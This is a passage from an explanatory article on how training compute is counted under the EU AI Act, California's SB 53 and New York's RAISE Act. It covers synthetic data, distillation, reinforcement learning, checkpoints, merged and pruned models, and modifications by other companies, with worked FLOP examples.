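California, unlike Europe, may not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, since the wording of SB 53 doesn't suggest that it counts. If every amount of compute in the example were ten times larger, training would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP and generation 8 × 10^25. The model would be over the European threshold with or without generation, but over California's threshold of 10^26 only if generation counted.

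Published estimates of other companies' training compute are a poor guide to which computation counts. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training but leave out synthetic data generation, so they may be lower than the totals those companies would have to calculate under the AI Act.

### Publishing the data

The exclusion for publicly accessible data lets developers reduce their totals by publishing their synthetic data. In the example, publishing the two trillion synthetic tokens would reduce the total from 1.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's annex has no exception for data that the developer published itself, and it sets no deadline for making the data accessible.

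The Commission's reason for the exclusion doesn't apply in this case, because a developer can easily distinguish its own synthetic data from the rest of the web. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but they suggest that regulators might still count a resource if the same developer released it shortly before starting work on the model, for example within six months.

Publishing the data lets competitors train on it too, so few companies are likely to do it just to lower their compute total. A developer that does publish its data and ends up near the threshold should calculate the total both with and without the compute used to generate that data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each case always needs its own assessment. A dataset released a week before the company's compute estimate was due would probably attract attention.

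### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student typically trains on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Epoch AI notes that distillation uses compute to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce its outputs.

The European Commission excludes the compute for training the teacher. It doesn't mention the compute for running it, but those forward passes contribute to the student's capabilities, so they probably count under the general rule. A forward pass takes a third of the operations of a full training pass, so a teacher with three times the student's active parameters doubles the total if it processes all the student's training data. For a student with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens,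 a teacher with 300 billion active parameters would raise the total from 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to run the teacher, but not the compute used to train it. Counting the teacher's runs is hard to reconcile with their view of synthetic data. If the teacher processes a fixed collection of text, the developer can store its probabilities and use them for several students, at least if the students share a vocabulary. The compute used to produce those probabilities should then be exempt under the reuse argument. Under their test, a developer could lower its total by having the teacher write text instead of producing probabilities. Their approach works better when the teacher evaluates the student's own answers during training, because those answers depend on the student's current state.

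Epoch AI argues that compute thresholds are less useful if they leave out the teacher model's training compute. Its example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Including the teacher would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times larger. Large companies now use distillation routinely. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, so their own training compute understates the compute that went into them.

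Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from its reasoning model R1, but the widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's training. The gap is fairly small when measured in operations, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own pre-trained base, so counting R1 would mainly add its reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for a closely related model, R1-Zero, used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Adding a similar amount would raise V3's total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well under the European threshold.

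Counting the teacher's compute would give every student a higher total than its teacher, although students are normally weaker. A company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then distilled a small one for phones would have to assign the phone model the higher total. If the company also sells the teacher, the AI Act already covers that model, so there is less reason to count its compute again for the student.

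The exclusion is harder to defend if the company never releases the teacher. The company could then sell only a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that has much of the ability of a model far above the threshold. The AI Act may still cover the teacher directly. Under the European Commission's FAQ, placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. It is unclear whether training a student is such a process. The Commission could also designate the student based on its capabilities.

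Epoch AI suggests research into better measures, more use of capability evaluations, and rules for applications or whole organizations, rather than simply adding the teacher's compute. The New York legislature tried another solution in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which separately defined models distilled from a frontier model. The enacted text may no longer include that definition.

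### Data from another company

Under the Commission's rule, the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data count no matter who ran them, including when a developer buys a dataset or generates one through another company's API (an online interface to a model). But the developer usually doesn't know how large the model that generated the data was, and the seller of a finished dataset may not reveal how many samples it rejected.

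In the consultation draft, the AI Office allowed providers to use documented "reasonable estimates" when precise information was impractical to obtain. The final annex doesn't repeat that passage, but a documented estimate should still be acceptable if it keeps the total within the 30 percent margin.

The margin applies to the whole total, so the compute used to generate a small amount of purchased data can be very uncertain without pushing the total outside the margin. Suppose one trillion of the 10 trillion tokens in the example came from an outside model with between 50 and 400 billion active parameters, and that there was no other synthetic data. Generating those tokens took between 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This eightfold uncertainty changes the total by only 11 percent, from 6.1 × 10^24 to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

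An unknown rejection rate can make the estimate even more uncertain. If the seller kept only one token in ten, generation took between 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total could be from 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The simplest solution is to require the seller to state the dataset's total generation compute in the contract. The seller can give this total without revealing its model's size or its rejection rate.

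If the seller of a synthetic dataset won't disclose the compute used to make it, the price gives a rough ceiling. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating hidden compute from its market value. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2. A dataset that sold for $1 million can't have used more than 500,000 hours, which would give 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's full 16-bit speed. Text generation normally runs well below that speed, so the real figure should be much lower. The ceiling doubles if the seller used 8-bit arithmetic. It doesn't hold if the seller charged less than its costs or sold the same dataset to several customers.

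Erben and colleagues give another reason to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is that a developer that generates its own data knows the full amount, while one that buys data can choose a convenient assumption. They mention UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. UltraFeedback is public, so the Commission's exclusion would cover it, but the compute behind a private dataset made in a similar way would be very hard to account for.

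A developer can also replace synthetic data with human writing, which is expensive but takes no compute to produce. Casper and colleagues want regulators to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that developers can't avoid one threshold by switching between the two kinds of data.

### Data used for several models

The European Commission's guidelines don't specify how to divide the compute when several models train on the same synthetic data. Their wording suggests that the full amount counts toward each model's total. If a company trains five models on the dataset from the example, 8 × 10^24 FLOP would count toward each of the five totals, although the company used that compute only once.

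Dividing it equally would give each model 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and lower the example model's total to 7.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. But the developer doesn't know at the start how many models will eventually use the data, and each new one would lower totals the developer had already reported. An equal split also doesn't fit the purpose of the count, because a model learns just as much from a dataset whether or not other models use it.

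Counting a proportional share of the generation compute is easier to justify when a model uses only part of the dataset. Each token in the example took 4 × 10^12 FLOP to generate, including its share of the compute used for discarded tokens. Training a model on half a trillion of the two trillion tokens would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of generation compute to its total. Training on the same tokens a second time adds training compute but no further generation compute. A developer that stores the generation FLOP per token with each dataset can calculate these amounts later, even if the team that generated the data and its logs are no longer available.

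## Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. Each output it generates for scoring is called a rollout, and the developer normally trains on rollouts soon after generating them instead of storing them for later models. Much of the compute goes into generation, which the 6ND formula doesn't cover.

### The cost of one step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. At each step, a model with 8 billion parameters writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems. The training program scores every answer, compares the score with the average for the same problem, and adjusts the parameters to make better answers more likely and worse ones less likely.

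Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N operations for a model with N active parameters. Scoring an answer takes almost no compute if a program can check it. In the first reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a pair of Cantonese language models, calculating the scores for 150 steps took 0.003 hours. If another model grades the answers, it uses two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes.

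Some developers also run a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The training program compares the two models' probabilities and penalizes the new one for moving too far from the old one. That takes another forward pass, 2N per token. Khatri and colleagues do without it. Finally, the update takes the usual 6N per token. The whole stage costs

C ≈ 2NG + 2RS + 2NF + 6NT,

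where G is the number of tokens generated, S the number that a grader with R active parameters processes, F the number that go through the reference model, and T the number used in updates, including repeats.

T is often smaller than G. If all 16 answers to a problem get the same score, none is better than the average and the model has nothing to learn from them, so Khatri and colleagues filter them out. Suppose a quarter of the generated tokens survive such filters, and the reference model processes only those. Leaving out the grader, the cost per generated token is

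2N + 0.25 × (6N + 2N) = 4N.

Applying 6N to the trained tokens alone gives 1.5N, less than half of the true cost.

| Share of tokens used in updates | With reference model | Without | 6N on trained tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10N | 8N | 6N |
| 25% | 4N | 3.5N | 1.5N |
| 5% | 2.4N | 2.3N | 0.3N |

Compute never falls below 2N per generated token, however few rollouts the developer keeps. If the developer filters out three-quarters of the rollouts only after the reference model has processed them all, the total is 5.5N per generated token instead of 4N.

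For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10N is 10^12 FLOP per generated token. A developer that has used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training would reach the European systemic-risk threshold after generating 500 billion tokens. If its engineers counted only 6N, they would expect to reach it after 833 billion.

### Tokens the model reads but doesn't write

When the model uses tools, G has to include the tokens the tools return as well as those the model generates. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training an open-weight Qwen model. In some of its reinforcement learning, the model searches legal databases, reads the documents it finds and writes a report. It processes every retrieved document in a forward pass, at 2N FLOP per token. The training update normally has to process the documents again, because the report's tokens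 depend on them.

The program also sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If the software keeps its earlier calculations in memory, the model processes only the new tokens. Otherwise, it reprocesses the whole conversation each time. In a rollout of 20 turns that each add 2,000 tokens, the final transcript has 40,000 tokens, but without stored calculations the model processes 420,000. An engineer who counted tokens in saved transcripts would miss about nine-tenths of the tokens processed, so G should come from the log of the software that runs the model.

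### Slow generation and waiting chips

Chip-hours are harder to convert into operations for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory, which takes longer than the few multiplications that follow. Generating many rollouts at once helps, but the benefit shrinks as the shorter ones finish. When Epoch AI estimates training compute from chip-hours, it assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training.

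Developers' own utilization figures vary even more. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report that utilization stayed well below 10 percent throughout the post-training of an Italian language model, which they attribute to small batches, generation and frequent synchronization between chips. Chen and colleagues used 35 percent for one reinforcement-learning stage, with an uncertainty of 16.5 percentage points, and 56 percent for another, with an uncertainty of 19.3 points. They measured these values on a smaller model and applied them to the large one.

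Utilization measured during updates can be far too high for a whole reinforcement learning stage. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 87 percent of a typical step in the larger model's second reinforcement stage. The average rollout had about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. If the program trained on every rollout and used no reference model, the update accounted for three-quarters of the operations (6N of 8N) in at most 13 percent of the time. Average utilization over the whole step was then at most 18 percent of utilization during updates. An engineer who measured 35 percent during updates and applied it to the whole stage would overestimate the compute at least fivefold.

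Many developers use separate chips for generation and training. In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, the training chips wait if they get too far ahead of the generating chips. The team reduced this idle time by running generation continuously and sending the generating chips new parameters after every update. A hardware-based estimate for such a run needs hours and utilization figures for each group of chips.

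Tool use adds further waiting, because the accelerators can't continue a rollout until the tool returns its result. Chen and colleagues allow a rollout up to an hour, during which the model may run code or query a live database. The code usually runs on ordinary processors, whose operations add little to the total. At 10^11 operations a second each, 100,000 processor cores would need about 30 years to reach 10^25 operations.

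For reinforcement learning, the architecture-based estimate is usually much better, provided the developer logs all four token counts from the start.

### Rollouts and the AlphaGo Zero case

Erben and colleagues count rollouts because they are inputs to training that depend on the model's current state. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched possible continuations and used its neural network to judge them. The network then trained on the search results.

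The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the result took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of 540. Counting only the training would leave out 99.8 percent of the compute. For generation to take up the same share of a language model's compute, the model would have to train on only one in every 1,600 tokens it generates.

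They argue that AlphaGo Zero's positions would lose much of their value if a developer used them to train a different model, so the compute used for search counts toward AlphaGo Zero's training. The argument is weaker for language models, since developers can also train other models on a good answer to a mathematics problem, as DeepSeek did when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on R1's outputs. Rollouts still meet the test because the developer generates them from the current model to update it.

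The European Commission doesn't mention rollouts by name, but its general rule covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. Rollouts that the developer filters out probably count too, since the Commission counts discarded synthetic data.

### Reward models, value functions and graders

The Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions. A reward model learns to predict how good an answer is, often from human judgements. A value function predicts a rollout's final score partway through the rollout, which helps the training program identify which parts of an answer were useful.

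This exclusion can be large. Training a value function the same size as the model takes 6N per token, as much as the model's own update. If the developer trains on every rollout and uses a reference model, the remaining computation takes 12N per token, including 2N for running the value function.

Erben and colleagues would probably count the 6N FLOP per token used to train a value function. They include the training of both models when two models train together and each depends on the other's current state, and a value function that learns from the model's latest rollouts seems to fit that description. For a frozen reward model, they count only the compute used to run it.

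Epoch AI objects that compute metrics miss reward models, even though the quality of a reward model's feedback determines what the main model learns. Its article mentions that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier" and reward models. Training a reward model can involve generating and processing millions of answers. But a company can use one reward model for many language models, so the reward model's training compute is as hard to assign to any one of them as an experiment's compute is. Excluding a reward model that the developer trains separately seems reasonable, although it gives developers an incentive to move compute from the main model to the reward model.

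The exclusion is much less clear when the two models share parameters. The Commission says it applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but under the same annex, providers must include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Some value functions are only an extra output layer on the language model, so training them also updates that model. It is safer to count all passes that change the model's parameters.

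The annex also doesn't specify whether to count the compute used to run a large general-purpose model as a grader. The exclusion covers only the training of auxiliary models, and the grader's scores influence every update, so the general rule probably includes that compute. If a grader with 400 billion active parameters processes every rollout of a model with 100 billion, it uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, as much as generating the rollout and training on it combined.

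Graders may also read far more text than the model writes. In Chen and colleagues' system, a judge model splits a report into individual claims, another call checks the claims against the cited documents, and a third checks whether unsupported claims follow from supported ones. The grader's token count has to come from its own log, because rollout length is a poor predictor of it.

Chen and colleagues followed the Commission's hardware method and counted the judges as a separate block of 32 chips in each reinforcement-learning stage. By their figures, the judges account for about 13 percent of the reinforcement-learning compute. This assumes that the judges' chips ran at the same utilization as the others, which they don't appear to have measured. Until the Commission clarifies whether the judges count, a developer can list them separately, as Chen and colleagues did, to see whether including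 them affects the outcome.

### How large the stage has become

The best-known outside estimate of the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, about 20 percent of pre-training, looks much too high compared with DeepSeek's own figure. Khatri and colleagues cite the company's paper for 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75 percent of the hours for pre-training. Twenty percent of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 would be 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the chips can perform only 3.6 × 10^23 in 100,000 hours at their full 16-bit peak. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, they would have had to run at 93 percent of peak to reach the estimate. With Epoch AI's usual assumption of 5 to 20 percent of the 16-bit peak, the total is between 1.8 and 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of pre-training.

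Developers of several smaller models published their hours or compute in 2026. One example is *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages.

| Model | Reinforcement learning's share | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' figures** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of chip-hours | Pre-training | DeepSeek, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
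| Thomson-1.0-Large | 44% of compute, 57% of chip-hours | All training after the Qwen base model | Chen and colleagues |
| CantoneseLLM v2 (two sizes) | 84% of chip-hours | All training after the base models | *CantoneseLLM v2* |
| Indic reasoning model | 1.4% of chip-hours | All training after the base model | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
| EngGPT2 (all post-training) | 0.6% of compute, 1.6% of chip-hours | All training | Ciarfaglia and colleagues |
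| **Outside estimates** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 20% of compute | Pre-training | Epoch AI |
| o1 | Probably under 10% of compute | Pre-training of GPT-4o | Epoch AI |

The high shares for Thomson and CantoneseLLM v2 would be much smaller if they included the pre-training of the models these two started from. Shares of chip-hours also overstate shares of operations when chips run more slowly in reinforcement learning than in the other stages, as the two figures for EngGPT2 show. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 chip-hours for its main reinforcement stage without failed attempts and 2,472 with them, while the Indic model's 763 hours exclude discarded runs and retries.

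Thomson's figure of 44 percent for reinforcement learning's share depends on a doubtful input. Chen and colleagues assume 85 percent utilization for the continued pre-training that preceded reinforcement learning, far above the 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues consider typical. If utilization was actually 40 percent and the other values are right, that share rises to 62 percent.

We can learn little from these models about the largest developers, which publish growth rates at most. Khatri and colleagues, citing OpenAI and xAI, report that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If o1's reinforcement learning used close to 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, which is Epoch AI's upper limit, o3's may have used as much as GPT-4o's entire pre-training. If o1's used only 1 percent, o3's may still have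 been fairly small.

Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and expected it could soon make up most of the total. That pace can't last long once reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training, because further growth then depends on how fast the company can add chips. In another article, Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

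Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. The claim is second-hand, but if it's right, an estimate that counted only pre-training would miss more than half of Composer 1.5's total training compute.

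## Earlier checkpoints, restarts and merged models

Reinforcement learning starts from weights that earlier training produced, so its compute is only part of the model's total. The same is true of any other run that starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. The training software reports the current run's compute, but the legal thresholds apply to all the compute used to produce the finished weights.

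### One model, several runs

The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model. This includes work after release and work by another company on the provider's behalf. Under the consultation draft, a provider's own modifications could create a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines removed that possibility, so a provider can't restart the compute count by releasing a new version under a new name.

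In the following example, a developer pre-trains a base model, continues pre-training some months later on newer data, and then adds reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Compute of the stage (FLOP) | Total for the model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Continued pre-training | 2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, including rollouts | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

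No single run uses close to 10^25 FLOP, but the model's cumulative compute passes that threshold two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. A counter reset to zero at the start of that stage would show only 10^24 FLOP by then.

Training done after a model's first release probably still counts toward its cumulative compute. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to activities "prior to deployment", which might seem to exclude later training, but that training still happens before the developer deploys the updated version.

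The total is harder to determine when one base model leads to two products. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, then 1.5 × 10^24 on a chat version and the same on a coding version. The Commission's passage on the lifecycle treats both versions as one model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Its general rule counts only compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which gives 9.5 × 10^24 for each version. The second reading seems more sensible, because training the coding version doesn't improve the chat version, but the guidelines don't settle the question. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole model families for this reason, though they don't propose a way to count the compute.

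A developer can use a family tree to calculate the training compute behind a single set of weights. The developer divides all its training into segments, marks the ones from which the finished weights descend, and adds up their compute, counting each segment once. In most of the difficult cases below, the hard part is deciding whether a segment belongs on the tree.

### The wording in California and New York

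California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. If every stage in the example above used ten times as much compute, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and the result would qualify as a frontier model.

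New York has adopted almost the same sentence (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment dropped that criterion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

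Both laws leave a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. They define a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and seems to meet the definition of a frontier model. But on the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much compute itself.

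The wording is also awkward for merged models, because it refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular and doesn't specify whether a second parent's compute counts.

### Steps lost in a rollback

Training programs save a checkpoint at regular intervals. If a chip fails, or the prediction error suddenly jumps (a "loss spike"), the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint, and the model loses everything it learned since then.

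A sudden fault destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of work lost is roughly

(time between checkpoints) / (2 × average time between faults).

Meta had an interruption every 2.8 hours on average while training Llama 3.1 405B. If every interruption had come without warning, Meta would have lost about 3 percent of the work with checkpoints every ten minutes, and about 18 percent with hourly checkpoints. Erben and colleagues estimate a 1 percent loss of utilization, which suggests that the actual loss of work was small.

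The Commission doesn't mention rollbacks. It wants providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and the discarded steps did update the parameters. But nothing from those updates remains in the finished weights, so it is hard to argue that they contributed to the model's capabilities. After a hardware fault, the program usually repeats the same steps on the same data, which resembles the recomputation that the Commission excludes. After a loss spike, engineers may skip some data or change a setting before they restart. The discarded steps then helped only because the engineers learned something from them, and the Commission excludes that kind of compute too.

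Erben and colleagues would also leave the lost steps out, since they count updates to the final deployed model. Casper and colleagues would include them, because they want developers to count all the compute they use. California's phrase "computing for the original training run" may well cover a run's failed steps.

A developer that excludes lost steps needs a log written at the time. For each rollback, the log should give the checkpoint the run returned to, the tokens and operations lost, the cause, and anything the engineers changed before restarting. The developer can then calculate the total with and without the lost steps. If a run keeps 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training and loses another 3 percent, including the lost work raises the total to 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. An architecture-based estimate from the final step number gives the lower total, while chip-hours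 include the lost work.

### Abandoned branches

A developer may start several branches from one checkpoint, for instance to compare data mixes for the last stage of pre-training, and keep only the best. The Commission's exclusion for exploratory research seems to cover the discarded branches. However, discarded synthetic data samples count if the developer needed them to find the best ones, and the same reasoning could apply to discarded branches.

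Whether discarded branches count can decide the outcome. If the shared part of training used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each of four branches used 7 × 10^23, the total is 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP with only the surviving branch counted and 1.08 × 10^25 with all four.

The case for excluding the other three branches is good if engineers compared the branches and drew a conclusion about data mixes, since humans learnt that lesson. It is weaker if software picked the branch and nobody studied the results. Casper and colleagues regard any exclusion of discarded branches as a loophole.

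An abandoned branch can also return to the tree. If the developer later merges it into the model, its compute counts after all.

### Averaging and merging weights

Developers often average the weights from several checkpoints of one run, which tends to make the model perform better on new data. The averaging takes only a few operations per parameter. Suppose the run had used 8, 8.5 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the three checkpoints were saved. Adding these figures gives 2.55 × 10^25 FLOP, but this counts the first 8 × 10^24 three times. The correct total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by counting only the compute added between checkpoints.

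Merging works similarly when the models share a base. A developer might train one copy of a base model on code, another on mathematics and a third on foreign languages, then average the three. For a base with compute B and specialist training u₁, u₂ and so on, the total is

C = B + u₁ + u₂ + …

With 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the base and another 10^24 in each of the three specialists, the merged model's total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the specialists' full totals of 7 × 10^24 each would count the base three times, giving 2.1 × 10^25 and wrongly putting the model over the European threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once. The Commission says only that the compute used to train the combined weights should be included, but counting the same operations three times toward one "cumulative amount" would be odd.

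The compute used to train each specialist model counts in full, even if the developer gives that model a weight of only 5 percent in the average. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues provide for a reduction. Counting all of it can overstate what the merged model gained because, according to Erben and colleagues, merging brings diminishing returns for the compute involved. They also worry that it could discourage merging, which is a useful technique.

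### Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing ones

A developer can build a mixture-of-experts model by using copies of existing models' feed-forward blocks as the experts and training a new routing network. If all the experts are copied from one model, that model's training compute counts only once.

The number of active parameters usually changes at this point, so the developer has to apply 6ND separately to the training before and after the change. For example, a developer might train a dense model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then turn it into a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion active parameters and train it on another 5 trillion. The two segments use 3 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 5.4 × 10^24. Using 80 billion for all 15 trillion tokens would give 7.2 × 10^24, which is a third too high.

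The rules differ if the experts come from different models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined in this way, and recommend using the largest total of any constituent model, which is 10^25. The Commission includes the compute behind any weights that a developer uses to initialize a model, so the combined model would count as 10^26.

The table applies both approaches to that case and two variations, before any further training.

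| Ten constituent models | Commission: sum | Erben and colleagues: maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, 10^25 FLOP each | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Unrelated, 9 × 10^24 each | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Shared base of 8 × 10^24, plus 2 × 10^24 each | 2.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

The second row matters most for the European threshold, because the sum is nine times the threshold while the maximum is below it.

Erben and colleagues argue that the combined model mainly draws on abilities its parts already had, much like a program that sends each question to the most suitable of several separate models. This argument is reasonable, because ten models trained on much the same text will have learned much the same things. Their combination should not be expected to match a single model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

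But their proposal fits badly with their rule for merging. If a developer averages ten unrelated models into one of the same size, the merging rule adds up all the compute, giving 10^26. If the developer instead keeps the ten sets of feed-forward weights as separate experts, which preserves more of what each model learned, the proposal counts only 10^25. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators reconsider if developers do this. Adding up all the compute may overstate the model's capability, but it is more consistent, and a provider in Europe should use that rule.

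### Pruning a larger model

Pruning removes the less useful parameters from a trained model, and developers usually train the model further afterward to recover lost performance. The remaining weights come from the original model's training, so under the Commission's rule on pre-existing weights, all of the original model's training compute counts toward the pruned model's total.

An estimate based on the pruned model's size is then much too low. Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, prunes it to 100 billion, and trains it on another trillion tokens. The two segments take 2.7 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a total of almost 2.8 × 10^25. Someone who knew only the final parameter count and the total of 16 trillion tokens would calculate 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

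Developers sometimes combine pruning with distillation, using the original model as a teacher for its pruned copy. The original model's training compute should still count toward the copy's total, despite the Commission's exclusion for teachers, because that compute also produced the weights the copy started from.

### When a company modifies another company's model

Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The criterion doesn't apply to the original provider or anyone acting on its behalf.

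The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. If a company updates all the parameters of a dense model at the same context length, it reaches the limit of a third of the original compute after a third as many tokens as the original training. If it uses low-rank adaptation, which takes roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of six, it reaches the limit after about half as many tokens as the original training.

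Sometimes the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model | Modification must exceed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Unknown compute, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Unknown compute, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 |

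The fallback is usually much stricter than the real figure, so a company modifying a model benefits from finding out or estimating the original compute. A company could add more than 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B without meeting the criterion, even though that much compute would put a new model over the systemic-risk threshold.

If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. If the original has no systemic risk, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification. But the inherited compute can still bring the modified model's total above 10^25 FLOP. If another company continued pre-training the 7 × 10^24 FLOP base model from the first example with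 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, it would add half the original compute and become the provider of a model with a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the original model is slightly larger, it's possible that nobody is responsible. Suppose the original used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is again 1.05 × 10^25, but the modification is only 31 percent of the original, which is below the one-third criterion. The original provider never trained a model above the threshold either. This gap exists for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a modification of up to a third can take the total over the threshold. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the modifier a provider.

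The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. A company that adds 20 percent more compute twice should probably count the total, since splitting the work doesn't change the result. It is less clear what happens if two unrelated companies add 20 percent each. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

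A third is a high threshold if the aim is to catch important changes in capability. Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can substantially alter a highly capable model, and the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used less than 4 percent as many chip-hours as pre-training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. It may change its approach, so a modifier should check the current guidelines. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on the scope of general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but probably means 2025.

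Casper and colleagues see a related loophole in their own exemption for open resources: a company could publish a half-finished base model, continue training it, and leave out the compute already used. To close it, they would count a developer's own recent releases and treat companies that formally collaborate as one developer, so that the companies can't split the work between them. The Commission's annex has no exemption for open weights, so the compute used to train them counts toward the modified model's total.

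### Carrying the total forward

A file of weights doesn't reveal how much compute went into it, so the developer has to keep that information with each checkpoint. Erben and colleagues recommend records of the cluster used in each phase, its measured utilization, the training time, the parameter counts and the assumptions behind the estimate. To carry a total forward, a developer also needs:

- the parent checkpoint or checkpoints, and the total inherited from them
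- the tokens, active parameters and context lengths of the new segment
- any rollbacks, and any branches that the developer later merged
- the compute used to generate training data, with an identifier for each dataset so that nobody adds it twice

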